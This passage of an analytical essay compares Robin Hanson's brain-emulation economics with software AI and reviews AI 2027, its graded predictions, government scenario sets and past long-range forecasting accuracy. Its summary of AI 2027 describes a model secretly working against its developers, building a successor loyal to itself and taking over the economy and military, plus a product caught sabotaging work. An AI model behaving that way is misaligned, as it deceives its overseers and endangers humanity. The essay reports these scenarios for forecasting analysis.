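Hanson thought the transition to software AI would be easier to forecast than the transition to brain emulations (ems), because software sells before it is fully capable. Software that does half of a lawyer's work has customers, prices and a sales record, so each stage is evidence about the next. Nobody could make a similar forecast for ems, because a partly working em has hardly any buyers. A simulated fly that finds most of its food is good science, but it earns nothing and doesn't help predict what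 an em lawyer would charge.

*Testing the automation revolution hypothesis* (2020), by Keller Scholl and Hanson, examined how automated 832 kinds of American job were between 1999 and 2019, and which features of a job best predicted this. The best predictors did not change over that period, so the paper found no sign yet of a revolution in how automation works. That fits a steady accumulation of tools, but the data end before large language models came into wide use.

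The assumption of steady accumulation now looks about half right. METR's measurements have risen fairly smoothly, without one breakthrough that left every earlier system behind. But Hanson also assumed that the value of software would be linked across tasks much as before. A better accounting program used to do nothing for translators, but a new version of a general AI model can improve at accounting, translation and programming at once, so many occupations may feel its effects in the same year. A few companies also make the leading models, which weakens the assumption that no single actor dominates.

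### Which conclusions carry over

Hanson's book is mostly about ems, but some of its conclusions don't depend on them. In his 2012 talk, he distinguished conclusions that hold for any factory-made worker that people can copy from those that hold only for workers who remember being human. The table applies that distinction to his main predictions.

| Conclusion about the em world | What it needs | Does software AI meet it? |
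|---|---|---|
| Wages fall close to the cost of running a worker | Cheap copies that can do whole jobs | Yes, once it can do whole jobs |
| The economy grows much faster | The same, plus machines for physical work | Partly |
| Each kind of work has only a few suppliers | Training is expensive and copying is cheap | Yes |
| Workers travel over communication lines | Minds that can be sent as data | Yes |
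| A larger share of world income goes to wages | Digital workers who receive pay | No, unless the law gives AI property |
| Humans live well on their investments | Property rights that last | Disputed |
| Workers fall in love, gossip and argue | Minds copied from people | Disputed |
| Workers peak at 50 or later, then retire | Minds that age and that nobody can redesign | Partly |
| Copies of one person trust each other like family | A shared past and a stable character | Disputed |
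| Teams of friends start and end together | Workers who need lasting friendships | No |
| Most digital workers live in a few dense cities | Fast minds that must talk without delay | Disputed |

#### Pay and growth

Both kinds of digital mind can be copied cheaply, so the arguments about wages and growth apply to both. The main difference is that a brain emulation can do a person's whole job from the first day, while software AI takes over jobs piece by piece, and people's wages may rise for a while before they fall, as in Korinek and Suh's model.

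Physical work is harder for software AI than for ems. Hanson expects ems to get used to strange bodies as easily as people get used to driving a bulldozer. Ems would already have a human's sense of balance and touch, though somebody would still have to build their bodies. Software AI has to learn balance and touch. If it learns them slowly, growth will be slower than in the em scenario, even if AI can already do all office work.

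Income also goes to different people. Brain emulations earn wages, but a company that owns an AI system keeps the income from the system's work. Even if the economy produced the same goods in both cases, far more of the income would go to shareholders with software AI.

#### Human temperament

Language models learn from human writing, so they can joke, argue and console, but human psychology may be an unreliable guide to how they will behave. A model that has learned only to reproduce people's outputs, like the one trained on a diary, may seem human in familiar situations and behave quite differently in new ones, and an economy run by digital minds would be full of new situations. Developers can also change a model's manner whenever customers complain about it. Hanson expected employers to search humanity for conscientious, agreeable people to copy, while an AI company can try to train those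 traits directly.

But ems might be less human than Hanson assumed. According to the memo, antidepressants, hormones and lack of sleep change how people learn and feel by acting on chemistry that an emulation would have to get right. An em whose learning rules were slightly wrong might resemble the original person after years on a strong drug. Its colleagues would recognise it, but evidence about ordinary workers would be a poorer guide to its behaviour.

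#### Careers and retirement

Hanson expects ems to retire because brains become inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, and he thinks this is true of complex adaptive systems generally. Old software also becomes hard to change, and firms often find it cheaper to start again, so new AI systems would keep displacing old ones. But his account of retirement doesn't apply to software. A retired em lives on at a slow, cheap speed and wants its savings to be safe, whereas a company can switch off an old AI model or keep it in storage.

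This difference matters to humans who live on their investments. Hanson expected ems to respect human property partly because ems would retire too. AI systems with no savings and no retirement would not share that interest in keeping property secure. Their owners would, since they hold property themselves, but this would protect other investors only while the owners controlled the systems.

#### Loyalty among copies

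Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people trust a twin. Clan members would borrow money together and answer in court for one another's actions, and clans would discourage their members from competing. A clan of lawyers might refuse to let two members take opposite sides in a lawsuit.

Copies of an AI model are at least as alike as copies of an em, but they need not be loyal to one another. One copy can negotiate for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller, and each may serve its own client well. Copies also lack a stable character, because the developer can retrain any of them overnight. If they did cooperate closely, it might be because they reason alike or because their training rewarded cooperation, and a developer could try to train them to stop. Nobody can do that to ems in Hanson's scenario, because their minds allow only small adjustments.

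#### Cities

Hanson's dense cities depend on fast minds needing to hold conversations. AI systems can work together by exchanging files and long written messages instead. Their owners might still put many chips in one place, but they could choose a desert with cheap electricity as easily as a city.

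## Dated scenarios and sets of alternative futures

Software AI is already on sale, so a forecaster can start from this year's products and write a dated scenario of what follows. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors did this in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its models, named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, from 2025 until AI surpasses people at every task. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy. When announcing the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland more modestly hoped it would "rhyme with reality" closely enough to help people prepare.

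### How the team wrote AI 2027

For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 they projected faster progress than those trends implied, because by then AI does much of OpenBrain's research. They express AI's contribution as a multiplier on the speed of progress in algorithms. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much of this progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. The team estimates that only about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power, so a multiplier of 3 would roughly double the overall pace if computing power kept growing as before.

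The team wrote separate background forecasts on when AI would automate programming, how fast it would improve after that, and what goals it might have. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game in which players take the roles of the main participants, and took comments from more than 100 people. Then they wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and basing each later period on the one before, until they reached an ending. They discarded this version and wrote the scenario again in the same way.

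Writing this way forces each event to follow from the situation just before it, but a mistake about 2026 carries over into every later year. Sarma and colleagues, who had AI models draft most of their April 2026 review and then checked and revised it, report that supporters like such stories because critics have to name the step they doubt. Sceptics reply that a story can be implausible even when each step is plausible.

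The team also agreed less on the dates than the title suggests. When they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians were later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that adding detail makes a story less likely to be true but more useful to argue with. He also said that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for AI that outperforms human programmers was 2030, about three years later than in the story. The final stage, from AI that can mostly do an engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone, takes a year in the story, but the team thought it could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

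### Two endings, and whether either is a do-little baseline

The story splits in the autumn of 2027, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model is secretly working against them. A small committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the model because China is close behind. The model builds a successor loyal to itself, and AI systems gradually take over the economy and the armed forces and eventually kill humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee takes the model out of service, brings in outside researchers, and builds new systems whose reasoning people can follow. Humans keep control, though the committee holds much of it.

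The team wrote the race ending first and says it was not aiming for any particular outcome. It then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point. The race ending therefore seems to be the team's baseline for what happens if societies do little to steer the outcome.

Yet people and governments in the scenario do a great deal. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI research under one company, DeepCent, and sends more than 80 per cent of new chips to a single site. The American Defense Department buys more and more from OpenBrain, and 10,000 people march against AI in Washington. These events don't resemble Hanson's competitive, lightly regulated markets, but they fit a baseline in which people respond as they usually do, because the governments act to beat each other and no coordinated effort changes the direction of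 AI development.

The larger difference from Hanson is in how many people's decisions matter. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, so the future depends on one committee's decision about one model. A forecaster can't predict that decision from supply and demand. Self-interest could also start the slowdown, since a company that catches its product sabotaging its work has reason to switch it off. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 for much the same reason, without any treaty. Both endings could therefore begin in a society that does little to steer the outcome, and the race ending is only one branch of the baseline.

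In August 2026, the AI Futures Project admitted that its supporting documents had implied an allowance for political and other non-technical delays, while some members were assuming none. Its forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, for example with no government stepping in to slow it down. Development would be slower if people responded as usual, because companies sometimes pause after accidents. The new dates are therefore early for a scenario in which societies do little to steer the outcome.

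Stories like this can also change the race they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. Chip makers adopted it as a shared schedule, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". If officials in Washington and Beijing believed that a lead of a few months would decide the outcome, they might start the race the story predicts.

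### How the stories have scored

Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. It was a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", that described the next five years of AI. According to the AI 2027 team, he foresaw models that reason step by step before answering, companies spending more computing power on each answer, broad American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million.

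Scott Alexander, one of the AI 2027 team, wrote "He got it all right" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, then listed exceptions. The export controls came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, as predicted, and AI beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2022 instead of 2025. The clearest failure was the prediction that AI-generated propaganda would increase, which did not happen.

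This is an impressive record for a five-year forecast, but the people describing it worked with Kokotajlo. The correct predictions are also hard to weigh without knowing how many of them other well-informed people already expected in 2021.

The team has graded AI 2027 more systematically. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened, and the underlying spreadsheet is public. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored each number by the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. If the scenario takes six months to reach some level and the world takes twelve, the pace is 50 per cent. They put the overall pace at about 65 per cent.

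| Prediction in AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI solves 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company earns revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| The leading American company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |

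The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories such as benchmarks and revenue, and then across them, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power and they didn't want it to dominate the score. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent.

The result also depends on which forecast counts as the prediction. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete at an 80 per cent success rate. This length was rising at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the team's model in which AI automates programming by March 2027. It was rising at 66 per cent of the pace of the curve the team had published, which contained an error.

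By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo used about 75 per cent as his working figure. At that speed, AI would reach the Automated Coder milestone in mid-2027; at 60 per cent, it would do so in early 2028. At this milestone, the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

But the higher estimate does not necessarily mean AI progress sped up. Between the two gradings, the team dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had turned out lower than the scenario predicted. It also began to estimate AI's effect on research separately for public models and for those that companies use internally.

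That effect, which the team calls uplift, is the least certain of the graded numbers and perhaps the most important, because the second half of the story depends on AI speeding up its own development. One uplift score was only 17 per cent. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the team attributed this mostly to their having lowered their estimate of the starting level of uplift.

Estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work, are unreliable. METR found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but considered this an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated a factor of 4 in an April 2026 survey, and Kokotajlo settled on 2. Self-reports deserve particular caution, since an earlier METR trial, cited by Sarma and colleagues, found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent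 longer with AI tools while believing the tools had sped them up by 20 per cent.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters as a group expected faster progress on benchmarks in 2025 than occurred. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, participants predicted a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81 per cent. However, they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue, predicting only about half the actual figure.

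### Why pace is not accuracy about society

A pace of 75 per cent describes only how quickly certain numbers are moving along a path that the team drew, and should not be read as a mark out of 100. Most of those numbers concern computing power, money and performance on programming tasks, and none of them is evidence of whether a committee would vote to keep using a dangerous model.

Many of the story's claims about society cannot be scored as running at, say, 75 per cent speed, because they describe events that may never happen, such as China merging its AI companies. The chapter for mid-2026 is called "China Wakes Up", and the team conceded in August that this had apparently not happened. The team's largest numerical error also concerned society. It had expected AI to become much more prominent in public opinion, but the survey it had chosen to track this showed no change. The team suspects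 the survey was a poor choice, since AI does seem to get far more attention than a year earlier.

The team judged in February that most of the other qualitative predictions were on schedule. Some were easy to get right, though. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that their description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it.

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often treat as one: somebody builds a capable AI system, many people use it, and it changes the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The gradings of AI 2027 mostly check predictions about building capable systems, with revenue as a rough measure of how widely they are used. Hanson's conclusions about wages and growth concern the third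 event, the effects on the economy.

Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But someone could predict the same fast gains and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, because they think benchmarks measure little of what matters in a job.

### Two slower default stories

The AI 2027 team invited people to write competing scenarios and offered prizes for the best. One entry, posted in June 2025, describes a "medium" future in which AI transforms daily life but never becomes superintelligent. AI can eventually do most of what people do on a computer, about as well as a person in the top few per cent, but going much further would take more computing power than anyone can supply. Robots and software meet people's needs, AI-made videos hold their attention, and human ambition fades without anyone losing a war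 or a vote. This is closer than AI 2027's race ending to a case where societies do little to steer the outcome, because it needs only companies that sell what people want and people who keep buying it.

The medium scenario predicted that easy gains would run out after mid-2025, treating step-by-step reasoning as a one-off boost. However, METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete kept climbing steeply into the spring of 2026. The scenario's ceiling on AI capabilities remains untested because it lies above what AI could do in 2026. At least one of its near-term forecasts was close. It predicted that a model would pass 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, in November 2025, and a different company's model reached 45. Because its early chapters have much in common with those of AI 2027, including agents that are expensive, unreliable and useful to businesses, a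 good score for 2025 is weak evidence for either scenario's ending.

Narayanan and Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk, published their own default scenario, "AI as Normal Technology", in April 2025, less than two weeks after AI 2027. In it, AI spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people and institutions have time to adapt. Sarma and colleagues class them as "economic skeptics", who doubt that capable AI would quickly transform the economy even if it were built soon. Firms have to reorganise their work, regulators have to approve new products, factories and robots take time to build, and workers and voters may object. After American manufacturers adopted electric power, productivity across the sector took another two to four decades to rise.

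The early evidence on AI is mixed. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, a much faster spread than that of electric motors. But a study of Danish workers found hardly any effect on the labour market up to early 2024, and signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a firm around one. People who expect fast change reply that today's slow adoption is a poor guide to how quickly firms would adopt AI that could handle its own installation and training. If such AI existed, this would be a good reason to discount the Danish result, but it is not evidence that licensing boards or unions would accept such AI.

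AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" can both be do-little forecasts under the same definition, because neither needs a large coordinated effort to produce its main result. They differ on how strong ordinary resistance is and how much a company can achieve inside its own data centres before it needs anyone else's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor's history covers technologies that had to spread through thousands of firms, whereas AI 2027's race ending requires only one company, its computers and a government that wants to win, at least until the AI starts building robots.

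### Sets of contrasting futures

Other forecasters compare several futures instead of choosing a default. They decide which uncertainties matter most, combine possible outcomes for them, write out a handful of the combinations as stories, and ask how a policy would fare in each.

The UK's Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 from five uncertainties, with help from more than 70 experts. It described two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty, which gave 32 combinations. Officials removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. *AI Scenarios 2030* uses six uncertainties because the office separated job losses from adoption. The other four are AI's capability, who has access to it, its security, and how far countries cooperate. The office now places each scenario on a five-point scale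 for each uncertainty.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with 25 factors and cut them to nine that would affect major decisions and were as independent of each other as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, "automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast. A "multilateral AI safety agreement" means that at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign binding limits on the most advanced models.

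Nine such questions have 512 (2⁹) possible sets of answers. The Centre narrowed these down by excluding pairs and triplets of answers that did not fit together. For instance, it ruled out an escalating American-Chinese AI rivalry without automated research, because governments would have less reason to race. Excluding one pair of answers removes 128 sets, a quarter of the total. The Centre grouped the remaining sets into about ten types and eventually produced five stories with two endings each.

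The Centre and the UK experts did not choose scenarios on likelihood alone. The Centre left out futures in which anyone can download a powerful AI model and no large-scale misuse follows. It said it did this "not because it is unlikely", but because futures with misuse are more relevant to policy. The UK experts likewise voted for variety. The share of stories that end badly therefore reflects the authors' priorities and does not show how likely a bad outcome is.

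The endings also differ in ways that have little to do with steering. In "Plateau", a story in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a company stakes everything on one huge training run. In one ending the run disappoints, investors leave, and cheap, modest AI spreads through society. In the other it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards. Nobody could choose the result of the training run, though a government can plan for either one. The two endings of AI 2027 diverge because of a decision, which a government can try to influence.

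### Testing a policy, and what is missing

Suppose a government plans to pay for retraining office workers who lose their jobs. The first two columns below summarise the UK scenarios for 2030, and the last illustrates how such a scheme might do.

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | How the retraining scheme might do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI progress slows, and job losses are limited to certain sectors | Small, affordable and useful |
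| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but wide use of AI still costs many jobs | Useful, but far more expensive |
| Augmented Growth | AI matches most people at most mental tasks, and many new jobs appear | Very useful, as there are jobs to train for |
| Transformation Economy | AI is equally able, but does most tasks without people, and profits go largely abroad | Poor value, with less tax revenue to pay for it |
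| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks, and unsafe systems pose severe risks | Almost no value |

The exercise shows that the scheme depends on new jobs appearing, and that the government needs another way to support people if they don't. Nobody has to agree on a forecast to reach this conclusion. The scheme helps in three of the five scenarios, but that doesn't mean it has a 60 per cent chance of success, because nobody has claimed that the five are equally probable.

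The Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations both decline to call their scenarios predictions, for sensible reasons. The Office argues that more data and calculation cannot resolve such deep uncertainty. A scenario chosen to challenge policy need not be probable, and a department told which scenario was most likely might prepare only for that one.

Without probabilities, readers still cannot tell which scenario is most likely, and this matters for policy decisions. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would save £5 billion in the Take-Off scenario but nothing in the other four. It is worth buying only if Take-Off has more than a 20 per cent chance. A government without even a rough probability cannot use the scenarios to make that decision, so officials will fall back on their own guesses, as many readers of the climate scenarios did.

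The two organisations also make predictions alongside their stories. The British office expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, and finds barriers to adoption in all five futures. The Centre writes that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because even existing AI can change work and culture. These general statements are the closest either set comes to describing a most likely course. They are weaker evidence than they look, because a claim can hold in every scenario just because the writers believed it.

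Planners prepare for a possible crisis over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts the same way. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. To judge what a policy achieves, officials would need at least two forecasts that differ only in that policy. The five UK scenarios can't provide such a pair, because they differ in many ways at once and none includes action by the UK government.

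## How well past long-range forecasts did

The grading of *AI 2027* covers less than two years, but researchers have also scored forecasts made decades ahead. Most of these concern inventions, weapons or borders. Hanson mainly tries to predict how a whole society would live, and evidence on the accuracy of such predictions is harder to find.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts rated each forecast, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for one labelled "What were they thinking?" About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better and were counted as accurate.

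Albright reported that the panel judged correct about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication, but half or fewer in each of the other eight fields, which included health, defence and biotechnology. Cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business were among the best-rated forecasts, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

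Albright's explanation is that computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so people could extend the trend. This is encouraging for forecasts of computing costs, on which every kind of digital mind depends. Brain emulation also depends on biology, where Kahn and Wiener did worse.

In this exercise, a forecast counts as a failure if the innovation arrived in 2010. That matters less for a scenario analyst who assumes the technology will arrive but doesn't predict when.

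In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls *The Year 2000* particularly accurate and gives its success rate outside computing as 50 per cent. That figure is slightly too high, because if 45 per cent of all the forecasts succeeded and computing did much better, the rest must have averaged below 45 per cent.

Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considered the charitable reading that Kahn and Wiener gave most of the innovations a good chance but did not expect nearly all of them to happen. He rejected it because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means chances of between 17 and 83 per cent, so anything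 on the first list should have had a better than 83 per cent chance.

By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Muehlhauser noted that nobody had asked other experts in 1967 about the same innovations, so we can't tell whether 45 per cent was a good score for the time.

### Forecasting the effects of technology

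An older study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), matters more for Hanson's kind of analysis. It compared predictions that Americans made in those 50 years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise helped little at best, and predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change. Predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

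A scenario analyst who assumes cheap ems skips predicting the technology, which past forecasters did better, and concentrates on predicting its effects, which they did worse. If Wise's result applies to such an analyst, assuming the technology doesn't make the rest of the forecast more reliable.

Part of the gap, though, may exist because a forecast about an invention's effects usually fails if the invention never arrives. Suppose 45 per cent of predicted inventions appear, and forecasters are right about the effects of 80 per cent of those. Only 36 per cent of their forecasts of effects will then come true, even though they understood the effects quite well. Hanson needs only the 80 per cent figure to be high, because his predictions are conditional on ems arriving. To find that figure, a researcher would have to score predicted effects only for inventions that people went on to use.

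Hanson (2009), in *The economics of brain emulations*, suggests that forecasts of a technology's effects are also poor because technologists, who may foresee the technology itself in some detail, mostly rely on amateur intuitions about society to predict what it will do. If so, trained social scientists might do better. Wise's finding about expertise doesn't settle this, since he studied technical experts.

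The anecdotal evidence about economists' forecasts is discouraging. According to Econlib, the economic historian Robert Fogel recalled a warning from Simon Kuznets, who helped develop modern national accounts. Kuznets said that economists in 1850 thought recent progress had been too great to continue, that economists at the end of the century thought the same, and that science fiction writers had come closest to an accurate forecast. He may have been comparing the best science fiction with the worst economics, but the economists he described were wrong about growth, one of the subjects where Hanson relies most on economics.

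### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser looked for better evidence on forecasts at least ten years ahead and found little he could use. He gives seven reasons in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

One problem in scoring past forecasts is vague wording. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against the true figure, which was about 370. But a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 doesn't specify how often a reliable forecast is right. When Luu tried to score famous futurists in *Futurist predictions*, he found most of Alvin Toffler's predictions too vague to judge.

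Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two available sources covered only those aged 15 and over, and the two sources' figures differed substantially.

Forecasters also rarely give probabilities, which makes their results hard to judge. Getting half their predictions right is a good result if they were 50 per cent sure of each, but a poor one if they were 90 per cent sure. There is usually no baseline either, such as a poll of ordinary educated people from the same year, so a forecaster can look skilful by choosing easy questions.

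Muehlhauser's other reasons concern what anyone could learn from the scores. Forecasters have little incentive to be accurate when nobody plans to check, and as far as he could tell, nobody involved in the best-known studies planned to. If one method does better than another, researchers can seldom tell why, because they didn't assign methods at random. Past forecasts may also be too different from the ones a reader cares about today for their scores to apply.

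Researchers can also score forecasts incorrectly. Muehlhauser commissioned a study of more than 400 long-range forecasts, and the researchers treated each one as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations on Earth would have in 1985. The researchers marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

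In *The Age of Em*, Hanson cites an analysis of about a thousand technology forecasts, which were significantly more accurate than random guesses even 10 to 25 years ahead. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random guesses that two similar studies used for comparison, which weakens this evidence.

Many of Hanson's predictions would be difficult to score too. He expects ems to be more religious, patient and grateful than people today, according to the book's *Introduction*. To score that, judges would have to decide which ems to compare with which humans, and how much more patient the ems would have to be. A monthly doubling of the economy would be much easier to check.

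### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a study that avoids several of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, he asked specialists and other well-educated people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them.

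Their main measure was the Brier score,

(f − x)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 90 per cent chance to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| Average Brier score | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
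| Other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| The same forecast for every case, set at the actual rate of change | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Nobody could have made the forecast in the last row at the time, because it requires knowing how often change would occur. Both groups still beat it. On nuclear weapons, specialists did much better than non-specialists. When they gave a country more than an even chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-specialists. On borders, specialist knowledge made no difference, and errors increased with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

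The nuclear forecasts held up well. If you picked one country that had become a nuclear power after 25 years and one that hadn't, the specialists would have given the first a higher probability of doing so about 97 per cent of the time. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up paper, reports this figure but suggests that the questions may have been fairly easy and the forecasters unusually good.

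Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 took part in 1997. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so a 4 per cent chance had to be entered as zero. Zeros made up 65 per cent of answers. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues say they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and happened to do so in a "placid period of history".

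Tetlock and his colleagues also asked about nuclear war, and the answers show how a quiet period can make forecasters look better than they are. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11 per cent, and the others put it at 18 per cent. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had occurred in the first ten years. Cheap digital minds would be a much larger break with the past than anything in Tetlock's data, and people who did well by expecting little to change might be poor guides to it.

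Tetlock's earlier work has a gloomier reputation than it deserves. Experts' accuracy declined only modestly with longer forecasts, although he once wrote that it "declined toward chance five years out". By Open Philanthropy's conversion, their forecasts for one or two years ahead explained about 16 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and their longer ones, mostly for three to five years, explained about 13 per cent, so they were not very accurate at either range.

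Averaging different people's forecasts helped in the long-range study, especially at 25 years, where much of the disagreement between forecasters was probably random error that cancelled out. *The Age of Em* has one author, so its forecast doesn't benefit from averaging. Over 150 people commented on drafts, but they were reacting to Hanson's forecast and had not made their own first.

### Forecasts about AI

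In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from subject experts and from "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. Both groups thought it unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

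Whether forecasts are too early or too late seems to depend on the question and on when people answer it. The forecasters in the survey that Epoch AI examined expected too much progress on benchmarks in 2025, so moving every AI forecast earlier could make some of them worse.

These forecasts cover what the technology can do, so even perfect ones would not show whether wages would then fall to the cost of running a digital worker.

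### Whether people foresaw the social effects

Hanson believes that past forecasters at least dimly foresaw the social effects of disruptive technologies. He wrote *The Age of Em* partly to disprove the common view that people can extend social trends, and perhaps foresee inventions, but cannot foresee social changes that break with a trend. A review on the blog Slate Star Codex quotes his main examples. In a 1900 article, the engineer John Watkins described life a century later. Members of Xanadu, a project to build linked electronic documents, anticipated many features of the World Wide Web. Hanson worked on Xanadu from 1984 to 1993.

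A reviewer judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins was right that people would be able to telephone and instantly send pictures anywhere in the world. But he also predicted that insects would disappear, strawberries would grow as large as apples, and ships would reach England in two days. His correct predictions were mostly of devices slightly more advanced than those of his time.

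Watkins wrongly expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q, presumably because other letters can represent the same sounds. The reviewer compares this with Hanson's habit of assuming that a competitive society will adopt whatever arrangement is most efficient. But employers profit from finding cheaper workers, whereas nobody profits from dropping a letter, so the comparison casts more doubt on Hanson's predictions about em customs than on those about em wages.

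Xanadu is better evidence, because its members were reasoning about something that didn't yet exist. But they were only a few years ahead of the Web, and Hanson is describing the success of his own colleagues. A participant in the discussion of *Futurism's Track Record* warned that people who don't choose past predictions systematically tend to pick ones that were right or spectacularly wrong, and Hanson's examples are open to that objection.

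Other forecasts failed badly. Most forecasters seem to have missed the role women would play in the labour force. EUISS's *What we got wrong* claims that no futurist anticipated it, but Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) has women working in an industrial army of their own. Later, several futurists saw divorce rising from the 1960s and predicted the end of marriage. Marriage did decline, but far less than they predicted, with rates settling in the 1990s at about half their former level.

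Forecasters can also predict an invention correctly but misjudge its use. People once expected moving walkways to transform city travel, according to Nautilus' *Why Futurism Has a Cultural Blindspot*, but they are now mostly in airports. Hanson is less likely to make this kind of mistake because he assumes that ems are cheap and do most of the work, but he still has to predict which jobs, laws and habits develop around them.

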